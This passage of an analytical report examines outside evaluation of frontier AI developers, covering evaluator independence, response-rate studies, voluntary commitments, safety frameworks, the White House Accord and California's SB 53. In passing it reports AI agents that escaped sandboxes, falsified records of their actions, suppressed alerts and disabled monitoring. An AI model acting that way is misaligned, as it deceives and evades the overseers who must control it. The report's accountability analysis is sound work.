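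Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because OpenAI chose credible partners and ran it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Using four organisations has an advantage over relying on METR alone, because they bring different skills and are unlikely to miss all the same problems. But each assesses a limited subject, so a problem that falls between two assessments may go unexamined. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce, at least, allow the evaluators to warn readers about such gaps.

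### Money, tokens and friendships

Payment by the company under review is the most obvious threat to a reviewer's independence. In an experiment with pollution auditors in India, changing who paid them made their reports more accurate. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. METR does accept access to models and free tokens (the units in which developers sell model use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

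Gyges (2026) asks *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no. Gyges points out that tokens are the developers' main product and that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. Some of METR's other funding is also indirectly connected to Anthropic. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving funded a RAND Corporation programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

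Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion is wrong, the donors' investment in Anthropic is a conflict of interest that a financial auditor would have to take seriously. It is less clear whether the conflict would make METR's reviews harsher or more lenient, because donors who hold Anthropic shares and also worry about catastrophic AI might well want harsh reviews.

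METR has also become less dependent on any single grant. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Much of that could in principle come from donors with similar ties, but it's enough to buy many tokens at market prices. Even unlimited donations wouldn't buy METR access to unreleased models, internal data and employees, since no developer sells these to the public. One reader commented on METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

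Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might approach it again, which gives Goodfire a reason to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz also thinks the assessment looks much like contract work. This would matter a good deal if OpenAI later presented Goodfire's work as independent assurance, but it matters less if the assessment is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers find faults, as OpenAI says.

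Reviewers' social ties to developers may be harder to manage than their financial ties. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. These evaluators would be hard to replace, because few people understand frontier models well enough to review them, and many of those people know one another. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest could still help. OpenAI's terms for its four evaluators, for example, cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

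METR's reviews of Anthropic are some evidence that these ties do not control its conclusions. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion, and in November it questioned whether Anthropic had stayed below its own threshold. The November finding is a weaker test of METR's independence than it looks, because it may have suited Anthropic. Amodei had publicly warned about AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares later that month to investors who might be glad to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. A finding that threatened a major launch would be a better test, but METR has not yet published one.

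### Assurance levels and the bank examiner comparison

A reader of a favourable review needs to know how thoroughly the reviewer could investigate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems over a limited period. At the highest level, verification is continuous and designed to reach correct conclusions even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The lower levels therefore require more trust in what the company chooses to show.

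Transluce's six-week pilot would rank near the bottom of this scale. METR's team at Anthropic has the continuing access that the higher levels require, but nobody has shown that it could detect a determined attempt to mislead it. The levels would not determine what readers get to see. An auditor could reach the highest level and still have most of its evidence redacted, as happened to METR in a less demanding review at Anthropic. A standard for disclosing the conditions under which reviewers work would complement the levels, and Transluce plans to use one, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1.

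Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings don't influence actual decisions, or if evaluators lack access or resources. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. A developer would find it harder to dismiss a refutation of its own claim than a general expression of concern.

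Reviewers' limited resources are a problem even where access is good. Gyges notes that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, whereas Anthropic has thousands. Six people cannot follow everything that happens in such a company. But they can choose what to examine without giving the company much notice, and if they choose well, employees will have to assume that any project might be examined next. EconoTimes reports Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator too.

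Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison holds for what they can observe, since both see internal records over a long period, talk to staff and notice when a company's practice differs from its policy. A visitor who tests one finished product would miss such differences.

The comparison between METR and bank examiners fails on authority. Gyges objects that a bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Bank examiners work for government agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or refer evidence of crimes to prosecutors, while METR can only write a report. Gyges considers the comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. That accusation goes too far, because Amodei offered the evaluators as a step towards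 verifying commitments and Anthropic has since given up its veto over their reports. Gyges wrote a month before those terms were announced. But the new terms gave METR no power to make Anthropic act.

METR has described its role more modestly than its critics suggest. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. Anthropic is therefore mostly responsible for any impression that METR is a kind of regulator.

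Redactions do more harm in a voluntary review than confidentiality does in bank supervision. American bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but supervision can still work because the agency that receives the findings can compel the bank to fix the problem. METR has no such agency behind it, so it depends on publicity, which every redaction reduces. Sending the unredacted findings to someone with authority over the company would help, as Transluce will do with OpenAI's safety committee. However, that committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so a public agency would be more like a bank supervisor.

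## Counts of company responses and kept commitments

METR's reviews and the break-ins of summer 2026 show how developers can respond to outsiders, but these cases are too few to show how often they do. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure this across more than three years of published evaluations. For 86% of the findings they classed as significant risks, they could not find a specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the evaluation.

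### How the Belfer Center study counted responses

Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Many findings in such reports do not call for a repair, such as a finding that a model is still bad at planning laboratory work, so the team narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings. Each had empirical support, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.

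They then looked for the company's response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It also had to be proportionate, and the company had to document it publicly and say explicitly what had prompted it. Only 25 of the findings (14%) had such a response.

The 154 unanswered findings behind the 86% figure are only 14% of the original 1,120, so the figure does not mean that developers ignored 86% of what evaluators told them. It also covers more than voluntary reviews. Academics can often test a model already on sale without asking its developer, and some may never have sent the company their results. A developer that has agreed to a review knows what the reviewer found, so the share of findings left unanswered in voluntary reviews alone could well be lower than 86%.

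Judging hazards by the developers' own frameworks was sensible, since a company can hardly dismiss a danger that its own policy names. But the count may have left out new kinds of hazard that no framework mentions yet.

The rule for counting responses is strict. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent appears to satisfy it, because OpenAI described the two flaws and credited CAISI. OpenAI's statement that some of AISI's reports led to engineering fixes probably does not, because OpenAI did not say which fix answered which report. Rewriting an argument in a risk report is not a mitigation, so most of what Anthropic changed after METR's reviews would not count as a response. Casper and colleagues therefore measured changes in practices and releases. These burden developers more than changes in documents, so a low rate is roughly what the earlier decision rule would predict.

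The word "proportionate" leaves the most room for judgement. If a tester finds a way to extract instructions for a dangerous pathogen and the company adds one more filter, two careful coders could disagree about whether that response is proportionate.

Governments seldom acted on findings to which companies had published no response. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and that only one of these involved binding action. At most one of the 154 unanswered findings can therefore have led to a binding measure.

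### How silent fixes would change the result

A developer that fixed a flaw without telling anyone is counted as not having responded. If developers silently fixed a quarter of the 154 findings counted as having no response, the true response rate would be about 35%, or roughly 64 of the 179 findings. If they silently fixed half, it would be 57%. The rate would pass one half if they had silently fixed at least 65 of the 154, or 42%.

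Developers have some good reasons to keep quiet about fixes. Describing a repaired safeguard may help attackers look for the next weakness. Developers also change their models constantly, and a later version may remove a flaw without anyone at the company connecting it to an outside report. But these findings were already public, so a company that had fixed one could usually improve its reputation by saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic did say so in September 2025, when they described their work with the British and American testers. Developers could plausibly have fixed a quarter of the 154 silently, and possibly half. A true rate of 90% would require 137 silent fixes, which is very hard to believe.

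Other weaknesses in the count make less difference. Some findings may have had no practical remedy, because a company cannot recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. If this was true of a fifth of the 154, the response rate for the rest would rise only to 17%. The companies also had only three months before the study to respond to the last reports, which came out in August 2026.

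A potentially larger problem is that some findings are never published. A government tester may tell a developer about a flaw privately, check the repair and publish nothing. Suppose there were 100 unpublished findings and developers fixed 80 of them. The response rate across all 279 findings would then be 38%, even if developers had silently fixed none of the 154. A count of published findings can miss the cases in which a review worked best, as well as findings that a developer ignored and kept from being published.

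Public documents can also make companies look better than they are. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, says that its focus on public documents probably led it to underestimate what companies do, but also that a company can acknowledge a risk without doing anything effective about it. The same caution applies to the 25 documented responses, since a company can describe a new safeguard that does not work.

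Counts of published safety tests have a similar gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. They averaged 95 releases each, so many of the 857 were probably minor variants that nobody would have tested separately. Even so, customers had almost no published results to consult when most of these models came out.

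### Data that would settle the response rate

The simplest way to look for silent fixes would be to draw a random sample of 60 from the 154 unanswered findings and repeat the original attacks and tests on the developer's current models. If 40% of the problems in the sample had disappeared, the share for all 154 would probably be within about ten percentage points of that. This would not show whether the original report contributed to the fixes, because a newer model might resist an old attack just by being better at recognising malicious requests.

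Finding out whether a review prompted a repair would require the developer's own records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a developer could publish a response to each assessment, stating which recommendations it intends to adopt, who is responsible for each and when it expects to finish, and then report its progress periodically. If the developer also published the date it first learned of each problem, outsiders could distinguish repairs prompted by the review from those already under way.

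Some repairs would still be too sensitive to publish. *Unmitigated?* suggests surveying or interviewing companies about practices they do not disclose, and collecting incident reports and enforcement actions as independent evidence. Interviews would work best if the interviewer could also inspect the repair, because a company has a reason to claim that it fixed everything.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

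A developer may fail to keep its own promises as well as fail to act on reviewers' findings, but with promises, outsiders at least know what the company agreed to do. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on all of them.

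A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, and companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher. Those companies had more experience with frontier models, and some of the promises may have described what they were already doing.

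The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over half. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could reach the weights. A company might do all three and publish very little, because a detailed account of how it watches for insider threats would help a spy. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how well the companies guarded their weights, though it shows how little the public could check.

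Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could keep its promises without leaving public evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. If the companies had privately met half of the indicators they missed, their average score would be about 76% instead of 53%. Wang and colleagues still think it fair to score disclosure, because the companies made their promises publicly and have said they support transparency. This is reasonable for accountability, but 53% should be read as a minimum for how many promises the companies kept.

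The yes-or-no indicators also gave the same credit for a small effort as for a large one. Some promises did not fit every company. Wang and colleagues point out that strict security for model weights makes little sense for a business that mostly does not train models. The 2023 text was also narrower than many people assumed. For the first seven signatories, it applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, so a company that never built one had promised less than its score implies.

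None of these scores measures whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models for dangerous abilities in 2024 even if it had not signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what the companies did that they would not have done otherwise. A company's own account would be self-serving, but the company would have to name particular changes, which outsiders could compare with its earlier documents.

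### What the safety frameworks promise

A company can keep all its promises and still be unsafe if it promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how much developers had promised by scoring the 12 safety frameworks that companies published after a 2024 government summit in Seoul. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Their 65 weighted criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is in charge.

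Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are much lower than the White House scores, which used a very different scale. Wang and colleagues based the White House scores on whether a company had published evidence of fairly basic steps. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they concede that low scores may be natural for such a young field.

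A more useful figure is the paper's "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matches the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. That score was 54%, so a developer with the median score could triple it by copying promises its competitors have already made. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. A lack of technical knowledge is a poor excuse for these omissions, because appointing a risk officer does not require a scientific breakthrough. Copying every good practice might still be hard for a small company, and some practices may not work well together.

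Vague wording lowered the scores further. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development, or would take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. An outsider cannot show that a company has broken a promise to act appropriately, so vague wording protects companies from the kind of scoring that Wang and colleagues attempted. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This also matters for the Belfer Center study, because Casper and colleagues relied on the frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard.

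Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their method: a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents, they scored whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. Their criteria also come from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the six people behind the scoring. Other experts might have chosen different criteria or weights. Stelling's team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute specific scores.

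### Grades and weakened pledges

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports the same trend among the largest developers in its July *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators, and asked seven experts to grade each company from A to F in six areas.

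Anthropic did best, with only a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Marks were lowest for plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, where the best grade was a D+.

More importantly for voluntary commitments, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change it made in the third version of its safety framework.

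A developer can defend such a condition because, if it pauses alone, a less careful company may take the lead and the public may be no safer. But if four developers each promise to pause only after the other three have done so, none will pause. The condition makes sense as part of a joint agreement with a shared trigger and a way to check compliance. The institute found that developers called for a coordinated pause without specifying what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

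WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR stations carried, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) were both published on 7 July. Both describe the institute's index, so they are not additional evidence. SaferAI's scoring is separate and came earlier, but it overlaps considerably with the index, which assesses safety frameworks under the same four headings that SaferAI uses.

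The claim that companies weakened their pause pledges is nevertheless well supported, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a safety framework. Axios's broader suggestion that the voluntary system as a whole has begun to erode is less certain. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, which it linked to approaching legal deadlines. Several developers were therefore expanding their frameworks while weakening the pause pledges, the most demanding promise in them.

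The index's grades are less reliable than its findings about particular pledges. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had scored it 0.14 higher, about half the difference between a C and a C+, it would have kept its C+. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may account for part of any change since the previous edition.

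Disclosure probably affected the grades as well. The five companies that answered the institute's survey received the five highest scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but their answers also gave the reviewers favourable evidence that the other four had not supplied. The index counts engagement with the survey as an indicator. It also counts support for a public statement on superintelligence, though a company could reasonably decline to sign it and still test its models carefully.

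Weakened pledges also make kept promises harder to count. Suppose a developer makes ten promises and keeps six, for a score of 60%. If the next version of its framework leaves out the four it broke, its score rises to 100% even though its conduct has not changed. A fair count has to keep the deleted promises on the list, or at least show them separately. Stelling and colleagues note that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate revision from a retreat.

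### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the newest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities), in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later reports list xAI's owner, SpaceX, in its place. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both signed the 2023 commitments and were among the better scorers.

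The Accord's four points cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and a company that breaks a "morally binding" promise faces no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more positive in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* and saw a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though with important questions still open. The White House was considering giving the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which may give the companies another reason to comply.

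The September text contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. The first two columns below give the dates and promises. The other two suggest how a company could satisfy each promise with little effort, and what would be better evidence of a change.

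| Deadline | Promise | Cheapest way to comply | Better evidence of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename an existing team | New staff, or new authority to stop a training run |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for a narrow review | A published scope, access terms and completion date |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | List controls already in use | Dated steps that outsiders can check |
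| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Adopt a standard that current practice already meets | A published standard and a list of what had to change |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of board members to check on compliance | Put a meeting on the calendar | A meeting at which the committee sees the auditor's findings and records its decisions |

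Someone using Wang and colleagues' method could easily score these promises as 30 yes-or-no questions, five for each of the six companies. All six could earn full marks by 1 February before any auditor had reported a finding because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board is even weaker, since a company could claim to have kept it by merely aiming to hold the meeting.

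The quality of the auditors will matter more than whether a company has hired one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a business interest, because strict rules would favour established audit firms, and Desai's company sells accredited AI audits. Their concern is still legitimate, because a developer that can choose any auditor, define the scope and keep the report private can fulfil its promise without learning anything unwelcome.

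*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an exit clause like the one in METR's spring exercise could leave the public knowing only that a review took place, even if the reviewer was competent. Under the Accord, such a review would still be enough for a "yes" on the question about hiring an auditor.

A better score would measure each company against what it was doing before it signed. OpenAI has already presented its four embedded evaluators as part of keeping the Accord, and Anthropic had pledged to admit METR before the signing, so hiring an auditor may require little or nothing new from either company. The Accord could make more difference at SpaceX. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so a properly staffed team at the end of December would be a visible change. The Accord could plausibly have caused that change,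 but so could legal duties or alarm over the summer's break-ins.

Scorers could also sort each promise into kept, broken or unknown and publish a range, rather than treat silence as failure, as Wang and colleagues had to do. If the evidence showed that the six companies had kept 18 of the 30 promises and broken 3, with no information on the other 9, the score would run from 60% to 90%. A company could raise the low end by publishing evidence that it had kept its promises.

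Once the auditors start to report, Casper and colleagues' method would be more informative than a checklist. For each serious finding, a scorer could record whether the company made a specific and proportionate change, how long it took and whether the auditor tested the result. Companies could give the auditor details too sensitive to publish, and the auditor could release only the totals. If an auditor reported 20 serious findings, 12 verified repairs and 8 refusals, the public would learn the response rate without learning how to exploit the flaws. The deadlines agreed on 3 December do not require a company or its auditor to publish those numbers.

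## What legal duties have changed so far

Breaking the White House Accord carries no legal penalty, but since 1 January 2026 California's attorney general has been able to sue a large frontier developer that breaks its own published safety framework. New York has passed a similar law. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect the most capable models and restrict their sale. These laws are too new for their full effect to be known, and developers submit many of their reports to officials confidentially. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

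| Law or process | Must outsiders review the developer? | Must it act on the result? | Who enforces it? | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No, but it must disclose how far outsiders took part | Only if its own framework commits it to | The state attorney general | A watchdog alleged a breach in February 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | Only if its own framework commits it to | The state attorney general | Nothing yet |
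| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission can order an evaluation, and a voluntary code adds outside evaluators | Yes, if the Commission demands measures | The European Commission | The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI |
| US federal testing of new models | Officially no | Unknown | Unknown | The government has released 132 pages, nearly all redacted |

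### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, and the framework must describe how it sets them, reduces risks, protects model weights and handles the dangers of models it uses internally.

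The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators. Publication lets customers and rival experts look for errors, but companies can give a regulator details they would not publish.

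SB 53 does not require an outside review. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and each transparency report must state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it used none. But customers can now learn whether a review took place, which makes a developer's silence a little more informative. Because the developer writes the summary, customers may not learn what the reviewer objected to.

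The duty to comply with its own framework can make a company's voluntary promise legally binding. If the framework commits the company to outside testing before every major launch, skipping the test breaks the law. The company can delete the promise without anyone's approval, but it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic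 risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals, but only from 2027, so no official count of incidents exists yet.

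SB 53 also forbids developers to silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Other employees can still report breaches of the Act under an older California law, so "illusion" is too strong. But an engineer outside the safety team who saw a danger that broke no law would have much less protection.

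The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a developer stood to gain $15 million from a change that cost $40 million. Fines would close that gap only if the developer faced 25 separate violations, each certain to bring the maximum penalty. The fine alone would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to delay a major launch, but the damage to its reputation if a court found that it had broken the law might matter more.

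### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. A year after the law passed, the report was still advising California on which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. It concluded that the state needed to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. With so much undecided, checks on companies' claims had probably not got very far. The report's contributors and advisers know the subject well, but not all are detached from it, because some have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency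 Services.

An early dispute showed how hard it may be to enforce a framework that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

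Before the new law took effect in January 2026, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. The law made the accusation more serious, and OpenAI publicly defended its interpretation. But if ambiguous wording is a good defence, developers have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks. Stelling and colleagues had already found many promises to act "as appropriate", which the attorney general would struggle to enforce.

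The summer's break-ins also exposed a weakness in California's incident-reporting rules. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm. That is probably the right conclusion, but the article omits the law's rule on models that deceive their developers. The rule exempts deception that a test was designed to provoke, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and some agents had falsified records of their actions. California could therefore argue that the attack was reportable, though it would have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

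A later case fits the rule better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) cites the attorney general as saying that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may well have reported it to the state, but the public would not know because the reports are confidential.

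State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that by September he was calling its failure to cover the attack a mistake. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Industry lobbying then weakened SB 53, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. An auditor at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have noticed that agents were using message boards during training, but OpenAI's own staff saw some of the warnings and did not stop the tests.

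OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the cost of this monitoring could create a "moat" protecting established developers. His objection has some force because OpenAI had just paid for much of the monitoring and its rivals might not have. It is weaker as long as the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be needed anyway.

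### California's suit against OpenAI

The most serious American legal action over the break-ins relies on laws much older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The nuisance provisions concern interference with rights shared by a community or many people, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

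Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. He says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and tested them without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. SB 53 imposes similar duties on misleading statements and compliance, and breaching it could in principle support a claim of unlawful business practice.

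The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for money penalties when a developer breaks its framework, but under the older laws Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be only $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation.

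OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major developer had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems, but that would not excuse OpenAI if it misled its customers. The court has not yet ruled on whether it did.

During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The two figures may be based on different definitions, but OpenAI gave the higher one to an official who could subpoena the company, whereas the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research covered only a period that OpenAI had chosen.

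Even with a subpoena, Bonta did not get all the information he wanted. He accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents and of sending mostly public material and redacted messages. The legal route was also slower. METR and Redwood published their findings about five weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, while California sued after 17 weeks.

### New York, Illinois and bills to require audits

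New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators dropped the original bill's ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the provision that bore most directly on release decisions.

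Two Washington think tanks describe a similar pattern in state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus among the states that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

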